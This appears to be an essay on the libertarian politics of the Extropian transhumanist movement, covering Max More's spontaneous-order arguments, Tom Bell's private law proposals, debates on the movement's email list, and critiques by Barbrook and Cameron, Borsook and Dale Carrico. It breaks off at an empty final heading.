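# The libertarian politics of the Extropians and the movement's outside critics

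## The Extropians and their libertarian politics

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that developed in California and on the internet between the late 1980s and 2006. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Most Extropians also strongly preferred markets to government, and some wanted no government at all.

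The movement began with two graduate students at the University of Southern California. Max O'Connor had studied philosophy and political economy at Oxford and had helped to pioneer cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) in England. He came to California in 1988 and founded the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell that year. The sociologist James Hughes (2002) recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that O'Connor renamed himself Max More as a reminder to keep improving. Bell took the pen name T.O. Morrow.

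Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* credits More with inventing the word "extropy", but Bell, posting as T0Morrow (1997), wrote in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* that he had coined it in January 1988. He said he had been reading about entropy and information and wanted a word for movement towards greater information. More developed the philosophy, and in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) he defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

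An email list followed in 1991 and drew thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another Extropian in person. More and Bell also set up an Extropy Institute, in 1990 according to the institute's own *Next Steps* (2006) and in 1992 according to Hughes. The institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale in 1994, the year *Wired* profiled the group, and four more by 2001. In 2006 its board voted unanimously to close it because, according to the announcement Fight Aging! reprinted in *Chapter's End* (2006), it had "essentially completed" its mission.

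Libertarians who favour a minimal state want government only to protect people and property. Anarcho-capitalists want markets and private contracts to take over even those tasks, including courts and police. Many Extropians expected a Singularity, a point beyond which change is so fast and deep that nobody can foresee what life will be like. In a 1993 essay, the novelist Vernor Vinge had tied the idea to the arrival of self-willed artificial intelligence. Hughes thought the idea suited libertarians because nobody has to organise politically to bring a Singularity about.

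### Order without a designer

More laid out the theory behind the politics in *Order Without Orderers* (1991), an article for *Extropy* that draws heavily on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He distinguished constructed orders, which somebody designs, from spontaneous orders, which nobody designs, though somebody may have set up the conditions for them. Cars, paintings and the legal structures of companies are constructed orders, while languages, crystals, living species and markets are spontaneous ones. A spontaneous order forms when the elements of a system follow rules with the right structure, producing a complex pattern that none of them intended. In a market the rules are private property rights, which More derived from self-ownership, and the remedy for breaking them is mainly restitution.

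Max More thought that people overlook spontaneous orders because they can be too complex for one mind to grasp, consist of abstract relations rather than visible things, and have no purpose. He considered their lack of purpose a strength. A market has no particular purpose, so people with very different aims can all use it.

His case for markets over planning is Hayek's argument from scattered knowledge. Satisfying consumers means coordinating the plans of billions of people. Much of the knowledge this takes is local, and some is tacit. A good shopkeeper, for example, may be unable to explain how she handles her customers. A planner therefore could not collect this knowledge even from people eager to help, and official statistics arrive late and need revising. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If drought ruins a coffee harvest, the price goes up, and people on another continent drink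 less coffee without hearing about the drought.

More then drew a parallel with evolution. Theists, he wrote, cannot see how life could have arisen without a designer, and socialists cannot see how an economy could run without one. He suggested that rejecting this shared mistake might explain why so many Extropians were both atheists and free-marketeers. He also gave examples from computing, including Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules about neighbouring cells generate shapes that nobody programmed.

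The parallel shows that order can exist without a designer. It is no evidence that such an order is good for those who live in it, since natural selection produces parasites as readily as eyes. The case that markets benefit their members therefore depends on the argument about prices. More did not claim otherwise. He denied that spontaneous orders are better in general, since some tasks, such as writing a paper, need planning. He claimed that whole societies do best when left to order themselves, with many smaller planned orders inside them.

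He then argued that governments had failed at planning industry and so would fail at planning the transition beyond the human, and that Americans should begin by dismantling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. But a regulator who vetoes dangerous drugs needs far less knowledge than a planner who sets the output of an economy, so the argument about scattered knowledge is not enough to justify dismantling the FDA. The case against the agency depends on More's second argument, made in a footnote, that its restrictions cause many thousands of premature deaths a year.

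The article stops short of anarchism. More wrote that whether protecting property rights requires a state was "a question I will not touch on here", and he referred readers to Bell and the economist David Friedman for the argument that it does not. He did not hide his own leanings. The bibliography in Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a fuller copy of the same essay, lists a 1990 *Extropy* article of his, under the name O'Connor, titled *Deep Anarchy*.

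More was less reticent five years later in version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (1996), a statement of what Extropians held in common that he revised repeatedly. It has five headings: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Under the last, More wrote that "we are evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" and toward a "polycentric" system in which autonomous agents share power and the economy coordinates their plans. He did not explicitly call for abolishing the state, but Bell's article discussed what might replace it.

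### Bell's case for private law

Bell (1991) claimed in *Privately Produced Law* that a government could contract out its army, police and mint and still be a government, provided it kept control of the law. The dispute between anarcho-capitalists and defenders of the minimal state therefore comes down to who makes the law. Bell wanted consumers to make it by choosing among competing suppliers, an arrangement he called polycentric law. In a note, he said he did not consider himself an anarcho-capitalist, only someone who would keep advocating real consent until he heard a convincing justification of the state.

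The next premise is that law is older than the state. Bell cited medieval Iceland, Celtic Ireland and the Kapauku of New Guinea, but wrote most about the Anglo-Saxons. Ten or twelve people, at first kin and later neighbours, formed a surety group and pledged one another's good behaviour. If a court found a member guilty, the group paid the fine, so it had a financial reason to watch its members and expel habitual offenders. Expulsion was a severe penalty because nobody would deal with a person who had no surety. Courts of neighbours heard the cases and generally ordered the offender to compensate the victim. Bell compared the groups to insurers and credit bureaus.

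Bell argued that this system disappeared because kings could use force and could subsidize their judgments with taxes, offering them below cost. He noted that Henry II settled one dispute over jurisdiction by having Archbishop Becket killed.

Bell next argued that competition serves buyers better than monopoly does, and, following the nineteenth-century economist Gustave de Molinari, he applied this premise to law. He cited commercial arbitration, in which businesses take a dispute to a private judge. About 600 arbitration associations were operating in the United States. The largest, the American Arbitration Association, reported 52,520 filings in 1989, over 36% more than in 1980, and arbitrators as a whole received some 90,000 cases that year. Bell concluded that private courts were winning customers by being quicker and more efficient. His figures show that arbitration grew, but he gave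 none for the state courts over the same years, so they cannot establish that business was moving from state courts to private ones. They also mostly concern firms that had an interest in settling.

Bell proposed legal insurance to handle the hard case of a person who refuses to settle. Suppose a builder takes a customer's money and will not appear before any court. The customer's insurer compensates her, acquires her claim, and arranges a hearing with the builder's insurer. If the builder loses, his premiums rise sharply or his cover lapses, and a credit bureau warns everyone else. A builder with no cover would find few customers, and an insurer with a claim against him could sell it to a private police agency or a bounty hunter. The holder of the claim could take money from his wages or, at the extreme, put him in a workhouse until he had paid.

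Bell did not expect rival agencies to go to war, because war is expensive and they could not fund it with taxes. He wrote that an agency that began to tax its customers would have become a state, so its faults could not count against private law. That is a fair definition, but it does not address the worry that private law might turn into a state. Bell replied that a would-be tyrant would find power widely dispersed, with no capital to seize and a protection agency resisting every step. Yet kings prevailed in medieval Europe, which by Bell's own account also had dispersed power and competing courts.

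Bell considered a 1979 economic critique by William Landes and Richard Posner the most sophisticated available. They argued that private judges depend on state courts to enforce their decisions, that private courts will produce too few precedents, and that overlapping jurisdictions will leave people unsure which rules apply. The point about precedents is a standard one about public goods, since the parties pay for a ruling that strangers can then use for free. Bell found the economist Bruce Benson's reply convincing. He reported that Benson drew partly on working examples such as the law merchant, the customary rules medieval traders used to settle disputes across borders.

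The law merchant is good evidence that private law can function and develop its own rules, but weaker evidence that private enforcement works in general. Merchants meant to trade with each other again and feared for their reputations, which is rarely true of a burglar and a householder. Bell himself recorded that royal courts took over the law merchant's local work by adopting its precedents and enforcing them at low rates.

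A different difficulty came from inside the movement. Bell expected most private courts to settle on a common code against aggression because, as Friedman argued, people will pay much more to be left alone than others will pay to push them around. In *Re: Lorrey's Dreaded Psychoses*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) asked the list to imagine a place where a devout Muslim majority takes offence at people who walk about during the hours of prayer. Believers might subscribe to a law that makes it a crime not to pray, or at least not to bow down as if praying. Unbelievers could in theory subscribe to a different law, but it might cost more than they could afford.

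This could happen if, to use invented figures, 9,900 believers would each pay $20 a year to see the prayers observed and 100 unbelievers would each pay $1,000 to be exempt. Each unbeliever would pay fifty times as much as each believer, but the majority could still offer $198,000 against $100,000, provided it managed to collect the money from its members. Friedman's generalisation would be true of the individuals but not of the totals. Finney thought the same could happen with other victimless crimes. He was not attacking the idea of private law, which he allowed might well turn out more libertarian than democracy, and he noted that the list had discussed it with approval. But a market in law produces whatever law people will pay for, so someone who values a particular liberty for its own sake has no guarantee of getting it.

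### The dispute of 1996

More posted version 2.6 to the list on 25 July 1996, explaining that many newer subscribers might never have read it. Two days later Ben Goertzel (1996), an AI researcher who sympathised with most of the philosophy, asked in *Re: The Extropian Principles* what libertarianism had to do with the rest of it. He argued that the state had emerged, as thought patterns emerge in a neural network, rather than being installed from outside, and asked why it was not itself a spontaneous order. He added that free markets tend to drift into monopoly, citing Microsoft, and that society needed some overall structure to keep governments and corporations from becoming repressive.

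More's first reply (1996) took up only the second point and left the question about libertarianism and technology "up to others". He argued that Microsoft faced tough competition from Apple, and that the internet had opened a large new field in which Netscape and Sun were competing with it. Microsoft had also just announced that it would open one of its technical standards, ActiveX, to an independent group, which More thought a true monopolist would never bother to do. He asked whether software would be better if the government decided what firms could make and at what price, though Goertzel had not proposed anything like that.

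In August he wrote about the state again, now arguing that governments result from a kind of spontaneous order but are not examples of one, because a spontaneous process can have results hostile to spontaneous order. He also doubted whether the process that produced governments should be called a spontaneous order at all. Property rights and prices govern markets, but he could not see what rules had governed the growth of powerful governments, which he attributed to accident, brutality and false belief.

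Sarah Marr, another subscriber, suspected that More's reasoning was circular. She asked how he could deny that central government was a spontaneous order if the process that led to it was spontaneous, unless he was building Extropian approval into the definition. In his answer to Marr (1996), More denied doing so. He said that Extropians like spontaneous orders because they are so useful for social coordination, but that desirability is not part of the definition and some spontaneous orders may be bad.

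That reply removes the circularity only if some other test can tell the two kinds apart, and the test More had offered was whether one can name the governing rules. Peter McCluskey (1996) challenged that test in the same thread. He argued that randomness is essential to genetic programming and neural networks, both standard cases of spontaneous order, and that ants organise a colony with false beliefs or none. He also asked what rules govern the evolution of wings. He even gave a spontaneous-order explanation of the FDA, in which members of Congress react without much thought to headlines, and deaths from bad drugs get more prominent headlines than deaths for lack of good ones.

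More could have drawn a better defence from his 1991 article, which counts an order as constructed if somebody designs and directs it. A government issues commands and pursues goals, so it is a constructed order however it came about, much as a company is a planned body inside an unplanned market. This answers Marr's objection but not Goertzel's, because if undirected processes regularly produce states, then confidence in them is no reason to expect a stateless society or to think that history is moving away from democracy. The libertarian conclusion needs separate support, from a theory of rights or from evidence about how markets and governments perform.

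### How libertarian were they?

By the end of the decade, More had softened the politics of the Principles. Version 3.0 carries a 1998 copyright, though Hughes dates the change to 2000. "Open Society" replaced "Spontaneous Order" among its seven headings, and the line about evolving away from democracy was removed. More now favoured the rule of law, described law and government as means to happiness and progress, and wrote that Extropians could pursue their goals in many kinds of open society, though not in theocracies or in authoritarian or totalitarian states. He also called the demand for freedom without responsibility "an adolescent's demand for license".

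Coercion remained unacceptable even for the good of the whole, and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* remained among the ten books to read first. The reading list on economics and society includes Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, but also Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* and Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Hayek and Popper both defended a constitutional state, so Hughes went too far in taking the list as a sign that the outlook was still anarcho-capitalist.

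Hughes had a stake in the argument, since he wanted a transhumanism of the democratic left. He circulated his essay in January 2002, and *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, by More's wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More (2002), rejected his description of the movement's politics as a militant libertarianism. She listed early figures with other allegiances, including the psychologist Timothy Leary, a "Radical Democrat", and herself, a former Green. Her own example supports her case less than it might seem, because Hughes's notes record that she won a local office in Los Angeles on the Green ticket in 1992 and resigned after a year because she found the party too far left.

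More called the essay slanted. When someone on the list proposed defining extropy as a shared transhumanist core plus libertarianism, More repeatedly said no. Chris Hibbert (2002), whom More had thanked for comments on version 3.0, wanted an argument instead. In the same discussion, Hibbert went through the five older principles and could place all of them except Dynamic Optimism under either the transhumanist core or libertarianism.

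Others told Hughes that vocal libertarians had become a minority on the list. More (2002), in *RE: Politics of Transhumanism, Singularitarianism and Nazis*, said he did not know the proportions, but he had noticed a growing number of less committed voices alongside the hard-liners. He counted himself among the less committed, saying that his views might often sound libertarian but that he cared more about results than ideological purity.

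Hughes reports a poll of list members, taken in February and March, in which 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Another 18% placed themselves between liberal and left in American terms, 5% were conservatives or moderates, 7% were apolitical and 15% chose "other". Hughes's main text describes the "other" group as mostly in favour of a minimal state, which would raise the libertarian share. More than 80% of respondents were male and more than half were under 30.

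This is weak evidence because Hughes gives no sample size, respondents selected themselves, and the combined figure of 56% does not separate people who wanted a small state from people who wanted none. The poll still counts against the claim that libertarians had become a minority, at least among respondents, though a sizeable group may not have been libertarian. For comparison, *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006) reported surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, a broader body founded in 1997. The categories Hughes grouped as libertarian, which included European liberals, made up 23% of its members in 2003 and 22% in 2005.

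## Press portraits and the "Californian Ideology"

The politics that list members argued about reached a wider public in October 1994, when *Wired*, a San Francisco magazine about digital technology and culture, published Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians". Regis had attended the movement's first conference, where the roboticist Hans Moravec told the audience that robots would inevitably supersede humans. Hughes writes that the article greatly increased the group's visibility, and that withering criticism from progressive writers followed.

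*Wired* itself stayed friendly to the Extropians. After attending the magazine's fourth anniversary party, More (1997), in *BOOK/SOC*, told the list that extropianism was well known around *Wired*'s offices and seemed to have "quite a few fans" there. This matters because the best-known critique of the period treated *Wired* and the Extropians as parts of a single outlook.

### The *Observer*'s visit

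*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, describes a Sunday among Extropians in Los Angeles and an interview with More the next morning. McClellan found a small group, with about 360 paid members and another 500 people following the email list. More ran the Extropy Institute from an upstairs room in his flat and admitted that it was just scraping by. At the Sunday meeting, members discussed a cable news programme that would report new genes and faster chips instead of disasters, an idea that reminded McClellan of Soviet bulletins on tractor production.

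The word "cult" appears in the introduction printed above the article, but in the article itself McClellan called the Extropians a loose association, which is closer to what he saw. More asked him not to interview Romana Machado, an Apple employee whom More thought keener on promoting herself than on extropy. McClellan interviewed her anyway, and she laughed at More's complaint. More had too little hold over his followers to be running a cult in the usual sense, though the group's special handshake, adopted names and private vocabulary made the label tempting. Seven years later the group still had a reputation as a "kooky cult", which Hughes thought might put off potential backers in industry.

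In response to environmentalists, More proposed privatising the air and the oceans. He argued that anybody can pollute them without paying because nobody owns them, and that private owners would make sure people used them more rationally. He added that Extropians had a selfish reason to care about pollution, since they expected to live long enough to suffer its effects.

The diagnosis is ordinary economics, but the remedy is harder to carry out. An owner has to know whose smoke has drifted over his property before he can bill them. A tax on emissions or a market in pollution permits would also put a price on the damage, but either would normally need a government to run it. Owners of the air might also charge people for breathing. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) recalled that his friend Sasha Chislenko, an Extropian computer scientist, told him, half joking, that people who could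 not pay for air should suffocate. Goertzel later learned that this was a variation on the argument More often made. More had spoken to McClellan only about pollution, but he did not explain what would stop an owner from charging people who merely breathed the air.

More denied that the movement was elitist. He said it was open to everyone and that its benefits would eventually trickle down beyond a rich Western minority, an argument McClellan called Thatcherite. The argument works well enough for many consumer goods, whose first buyers pay high prices that later fall, but it is weaker for a technology that raises its buyers' earning power, because the first buyers can use their head start to get further ahead.

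Hughes quotes a 1999 document in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and other members of the World Transhumanist Association also argued that new technology eventually reaches the poor. But they conceded that if only the richest could afford to amplify their intelligence at first, the rich might become richer still, and they suggested taxes and free services for any society that found this unacceptable. Goertzel thought the trickle-down argument plausible but wrong. He complained that libertarians, including Extropians, wrote so little about it that he wondered how seriously they took it.

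McClellan wrote that scientists in respectable American research laboratories could be heard discussing the same ideas as the Extropians, and that the group's extremism made it a "revealing mirror to modern American techno-culture". He named no laboratory, but Moravec, a working roboticist, is one example of such a scientist.

### Barbrook and Cameron's argument

Five months later, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), two members of the Hypermedia Research Centre at the University of Westminster, offered a theory of that culture in *The Californian Ideology*, a polemic for the London magazine *Mute*. The title was their name for what they saw as a new orthodoxy about technology and politics. By 14 December an extended version was circulating on nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture, and the journal *Science as Culture* published it in 1996.

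Barbrook and Cameron argued that by the 1990s, writers, hackers and entrepreneurs on the West Coast had combined the personal freedom of the hippies with the free-market economics of Ronald Reagan's supporters. The combination was unexpected because the hippies had wanted a social revolution, while Reagan's supporters wanted unfettered private enterprise. In May 1969 Reagan, then governor of California, had sent armed police to clear hippie protesters from People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment.

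Technological determinism made the combination possible. This is the belief that technology drives social change in a direction that politics cannot much alter. In the 1960s the media theorist Marshall McLuhan had predicted that electronic media would overthrow the power of big business and big government. Radicals took this to mean an "electronic agora", in which everyone could speak freely and communities would share what they made. Conservatives such as Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, expected an electronic marketplace instead. Someone who believes that technology will bring freedom by itself does not need to choose between these futures or fight for either. Hostility to the state also helped join the two camps, since the left resented its military spending and the right resented its interference with markets.

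Barbrook and Cameron argued that this mixture attracted the "virtual class", a term they borrowed for the engineers, programmers, game developers and other skilled people on whom the technology and media companies depended. Its members were well paid and largely controlled their own working hours, but they worked on fixed-term contracts with no job security. They could not challenge the market they depended on for work, and they disliked being told what to do. The Californian Ideology appealed to them by presenting their position as freedom and promising each of them the chance to become a successful entrepreneur.

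Barbrook and Cameron then argued that public money had built much of what the ideologues credited to free enterprise. They began with the £17,470 that the British government granted towards Charles Babbage's Difference Engine. They wrongly called it the first computer; it was a calculating machine, and Babbage never finished it. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. The internet depended almost completely on federal money for its first twenty years. Hobbyists also contributed, inventing the personal computer because they wanted cheap machines of their own. California owed its irrigation, highways and universities to government, and its high-tech companies had depended on defence contracts for decades.

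This history refutes the claim that private enterprise alone created the computer industry. It also counts against More's case against government planning, because governments paid for the network his movement met on. But it does not show that private firms would never have produced the same technologies, or that a government that pays for research should control how people use the results.

Finally, Barbrook and Cameron argued that the ideology ignored race and class. Its followers wanted a "Jeffersonian democracy" online, but Thomas Jefferson owned nearly 200 slaves. In Silicon Valley, poorly paid workers without unions made the chips, and telephone companies were skipping poor districts as they built new services. Barbrook and Cameron thought many in the virtual class preferred not to notice, partly because admitting how much public money their companies had received would strengthen the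 case for taxing them.

Barbrook and Cameron extended the comparison with slavery to artificial intelligence. They wrote that rich white Californians depended on darker-skinned workers and feared them, and so dreamed of mechanical slaves. In both versions of the essay they called the dream impossible, because technology "can never remove the necessity for humans to invent, build and maintain" machines. Later developments have weakened the claim about invention. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. People still do most of the physical work of making chips and building data centres, so the rest of the claim holds for now. But Barbrook and Cameron wrote "never", and they gave no reason why machines could not eventually do those jobs too.

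### How well the theory fits the Extropians

In the *Mute* version, Barbrook and Cameron mention the "Extropian cult" once, near the beginning, as the source of a "post-human" philosophy then fashionable among European artists and academics. They kept that remark in the extended text and added a more serious one, in which they present the Extropians, who dream of leaving the human body to become living machines, as the extreme case of a privileged class looking after itself. They compare the Extropians to the dynasties in William Gibson's novels and say the Extropians expect social privilege to make them immortal.

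Barbrook and Cameron had not studied the Extropians closely. In "The Californian Ideology", they cited only the group's list of frequently asked questions for its programme. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area, and had worked from books, magazines and the internet. He described the essay as a critique of *Wired*'s "neoliberal obsessions".

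The free-market half of the theory fits the Extropians easily. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s executive editor, saw the invisible hand of the market and Darwinian evolution as the same thing. Max More had drawn a similar parallel in 1991, and he later put Kelly's book *Out of Control* on his reading list.

The countercultural half of the Californian Ideology fits the Extropians less well. They took their politics from Hayek, Ayn Rand and David Friedman, who owed nothing to the hippies' communes or their hopes of an ecological society. More regarded environmental activists as opponents, and his line about evolving away from democracy is hard to reconcile with an electronic agora. Still, the Extropian reading list included Timothy Leary, the psychologist who promoted LSD, and the novelist Robert Anton Wilson. Barbrook and Cameron cite a hero from Wilson's fiction as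 a "more psychedelic" version of the rugged individualist in older science fiction. More told McClellan that trying smart drugs and unconventional ways of living was very Extropian. Machado, for example, was bisexual and had several serious relationships at once. The Extropians thus kept the counterculture's experiments in living but dropped its collective politics, as Barbrook and Cameron said the whole virtual class had done.

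Barbrook told Schneider that only California in the 1990s could have produced this mixture. Max More's background fits that claim poorly. By his own account, he discovered anarchism, libertarianism and free-market economics as a teenager in Britain and brought them with him to California.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Many Extropians expected a Singularity that nobody would need to organise. But Hughes reports that in 2001 Natasha Vita-More announced a political action group to defend biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI against their opponents. People who were sure that politics could not stop technology would have had little reason to start such a group.

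McClellan describes the members as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and scientists, which is close to Barbrook and Cameron's account of the virtual class. This does not show that the members' class caused their beliefs, since most programmers were not Extropians. More also said that the benefits would spread, not that privilege would make anyone immortal. Barbrook and Cameron would have had a stronger argument if they had said that the rich would be able to buy longer lives first, whatever the Extropians hoped.

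### The replies

Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, count seven published responses to the essay. Louis Rossetto, *Wired*'s founding editor, wrote the angriest. He dismissed the essay as a "Marxist/Fabian kneejerk" by people who did not understand how technology spreads. He argued that wealthy early adopters have to buy new products quickly and at high prices before the products can become cheap enough for everyone. This was More's trickle-down argument with an added explanation of how prices fall, and it has the same weakness when a product gives its buyers an advantage over other people.

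Rossetto also confirmed part of the critique he was attacking. In *What Kind of Libertarian?*, an interview by Hudson (1996), he said that central power was no longer even possible, that a "new, spontaneous order" was emerging, and that the left should "stop fighting the inevitable". He compared blaming *Wired* for reporting this to blaming a weather forecaster for the weather. This was a clear statement of technological determinism. Yet in the same interview he was proud that *Wired* had fought for freedom online, and he complained about the Communications Decency Act, a law restricting online speech that a federal court had found unconstitutional. If the state were as powerless as he said, the law would not have been worth fighting.

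Jeffrey Kaplan, who described himself as a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that utopian hopes for technology had hardly defined it. He also accused Barbrook and Cameron of the same naivety and elitism they saw in McLuhan's followers. His historical objection is a fair criticism of the *Mute* version, which hardly mentions the hippies who distrusted technology. But in the extended text, Barbrook and Cameron wrote that some hippies rejected scientific progress and wanted to return to nature, and they traced the ideology only to those who welcomed machines.

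Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) provided much better evidence for that narrower claim. As Hepp and colleagues summarise it, Turner followed a network around Stewart Brand, who in 1968 published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for living independently. The network had close ties to the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists imagined the personal computer, to an early online community called the WELL, and later to *Wired*. Turner used many historical documents to show how a libertarian idea of a commercial internet grew out of this part of the counterculture. His account supports Barbrook and Cameron on *Wired* and its circle. The Extropians need a separate explanation because their founders came to their politics through economics and philosophy.

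As an alternative, Barbrook and Cameron proposed that Europe combine state intervention, private business and amateur invention. Their model was Minitel, the French network that grew quickly because the state telephone company gave away the terminals. The Italian writer Franco Berardi attacked this proposal. He thought Europe's technological decline showed the need for some other approach. Barbrook later told Schneider that a Europe-wide Minitel might have led to a different path, but conceded that getting the national telephone monopolies to work together would have been really difficult.

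The game designer Celia Pearce, herself a member of the virtual class, broadly agreed with the critique but thought its portrait of her colleagues was unfair. She stressed the personal risks they took and how freely they taught one another.

Neither of the futures that Barbrook and Cameron described turned out as its supporters had hoped. According to Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, the electronic agora became a set of largely unregulated social media platforms, and the electronic marketplace became an economy of platforms and surveillance. That outcome counts against Rossetto's prediction that the new economy would be "inherently" hostile to hierarchy, since a platform's owner sets its rules.

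### Indifference and selfishness

Other critics focused more on how the Extropians regarded other people than on where their ideas came from. In 1993, the cultural critic Mark Dery asked Moravec what his robots would mean for society and the economy. In Goertzel's account, Moravec replied that this was "largely irrelevant", because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that failed lives had always been part of evolution, and that what mattered in the long run was what was left over. When Dery said he would not equate failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, Moravec answered, "But I would."

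Moravec conflated a prediction with a value judgment. Robots might make human choices irrelevant to the distant future, but that would not make human suffering in the meantime unimportant. Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. He also pointed out that More, who drew on Nietzsche's idea of a higher human type, had written that such a being would "exude benevolence". The exchange is therefore poor evidence of what Extropians in general believed. But Moravec was prominent in the movement. Hughes describes him as a member of the Extropian board, and the movement chose him to open its first conference.

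In his book *Escape Velocity*, Dery also accused the Extropians and similar groups of "body-loathing". More had answered the same charge in 1995, when McClellan raised it. "I like my body a great deal," he said, adding that people would want new bodies and more effective brains rather than no bodies at all. Machado looked forward to transcending "meat bodies", but she also told McClellan that she hoped to be the world's most beautiful 83-year-old woman.

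Paulina Borsook, a *Wired* contributor, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She later expanded her criticism of Silicon Valley's libertarians into a book, *Cyberselfish*. When Hudson asked about her, Rossetto complained that she attacked libertarians without offering a hopeful left-wing programme of her own, but that would not make her criticism wrong.

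Hughes reports Borsook's charges but not More's replies in the debate. More had answered the charge of elitism in the *Observer*, and in version 3.0 of his Principles he insisted that liberty must come with personal responsibility, which addressed the charge of selfishness. Hughes reads that version as a departure from Rand's enlightened selfishness and suggests that More was responding partly to developments that included this criticism, but cites no statement from More confirming it.

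## Dale Carrico's critique of superlative futurology

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the way transhumanists of every kind talked about the future, whereas Dery and Borsook had attacked the Extropians' attitude to other people. Carrico published his criticism mostly on his blog, *Amor Mundi*. The name means "love of the world" and was the motto of the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought of politics as people with different views arguing and acting together.

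Carrico did not oppose new technology. He wanted universal healthcare, more public money for research, and a democratic say in how the burdens and benefits of new techniques are shared. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank Bostrom co-founded, and he considered Hughes a friend.

### What makes futurology superlative

Carrico (2013) distinguished mainstream from superlative futurology in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, an essay for the journal *Existenz*. Mainstream futurology consists of the trend-spotting and scenario-writing in World Bank reports, think-tank papers and TED talks. A company that sells anti-ageing cream with pictures of DNA is also practising it. Superlative futurologists take its exaggerations much further. They promise superintelligence, bodies with vastly greater powers (including "superlongevity",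 or something close to immortality) and superabundance, meaning so much wealth that nobody has to fight over it.

Carrico accepted scientific forecasting, since every science builds models of how things behave and so gives people some idea of what to expect. But he argued that trends are only stories people tell about past changes, often to recommend a course of action while seeming to describe one. This is too sweeping, because anyone can extend a clearly measured trend and check the result, as they can with a model.

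Carrico also disagreed with opponents of technology. He thought it made no sense to be for or against technology in general, because there are only particular techniques, which help some people and harm others. He was equally critical of conservatives who defend human nature against enhancement. In his view, they and the transhumanists both let a self-appointed few decide what a proper human being is, when the choice should belong to informed people acting without pressure.

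In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched each promise of superlative futurology with an attribute of God and an ordinary human concern. Superintelligence corresponds to omniscience and well-founded knowledge, superlongevity to omnipotence and healthcare that people freely choose, and superabundance to perfect benevolence and shared wealth. He argued that the religious association makes each promise exciting, while the ordinary concern gives it whatever sense it has. He added that theologians had never reconciled God's attributes with one another, and that the superlative aims were therefore incoherent in principle.

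Carrico's argument about incoherence proves less than he wanted because it works only against people who expect technology to be literally godlike, which he granted it could not be. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person without knowing everything, and someone could live for 300 years without being omnipotent.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, made a similar point from the religious side. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) agreed that superlative talk was nonsensical and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depends on it. He wrote that some theologies have gods who are still progressing, and that criticism of absolutes does not apply to them. Carrico had suggested that transhumanism without the exaggeration would be only his own support for healthcare and free choice. Cannon replied that it would keep a religious power to move people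 who would otherwise do nothing. That difference is real, but it concerns motivation and does not give transhumanists a distinct claim about what technology can do.

Carrico called his opponents "Robot Cultists". A writer for The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, objected that more transhumanists wanted biological enhancement than wanted robots, that the comparison with cults was mostly wrong, and that repeating the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as the people he was criticising. But the same writer called one of Carrico's attacks on transhumanist wishful thinking "pretty much spot-on". The label made it easy for transhumanists to dismiss his arguments as name-calling, and several did.

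### Progress and destiny

Carrico argued that progress is always progress towards some end, and that people disagree about ends. Even training an athlete uses up time she could have spent on something else. So nobody can call a technical change progress without saying whom it helps, what is given up for it and what the risks are. Bringing the benefits to people then takes funding, testing, regulation, education and fair distribution, which they have to win politically.

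People who believe in destiny leave this work out, expecting faster chips or exponentially growing medical knowledge to bring about the outcome on their own. Carrico listed earlier promises of this sort. Nuclear power was going to be too cheap to meter, computers were going to bring the paperless office, and automation was going to give everyone more leisure. He wrote that without strong unions and progressive taxes, the gains from automation went to the rich. His list is selective, since it omits promises that came true, but automation is still a good example because it arrived without the promised leisure.

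The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov responded to Carrico by embracing all three "super" goals as "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought achieving them was "seemingly inevitable" as long as civilisation kept progressing and avoided both self-destruction and a global fundamentalist dictatorship. Carrico complained of this language of destiny, although Anissimov attached conditions and urged people to work for the goals. Anissimov also wrote that making a technology available to everyone begins with making it available to someone, which is close to More's trickle-down argument.

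Carrico replied that if the goals are only better medicine, software and manufacturing, nearly everyone already supports them and nobody needs a movement. If they are something else, he argued, the movement cannot claim the prestige of the scientists who do that work. But researchers can also use ordinary science to pursue an unusually ambitious goal. A laboratory that wants to slow ageing itself will choose different experiments from one that studies a single disease, so the goal makes a practical difference even if nobody fully achieves it.

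### From fear to politics

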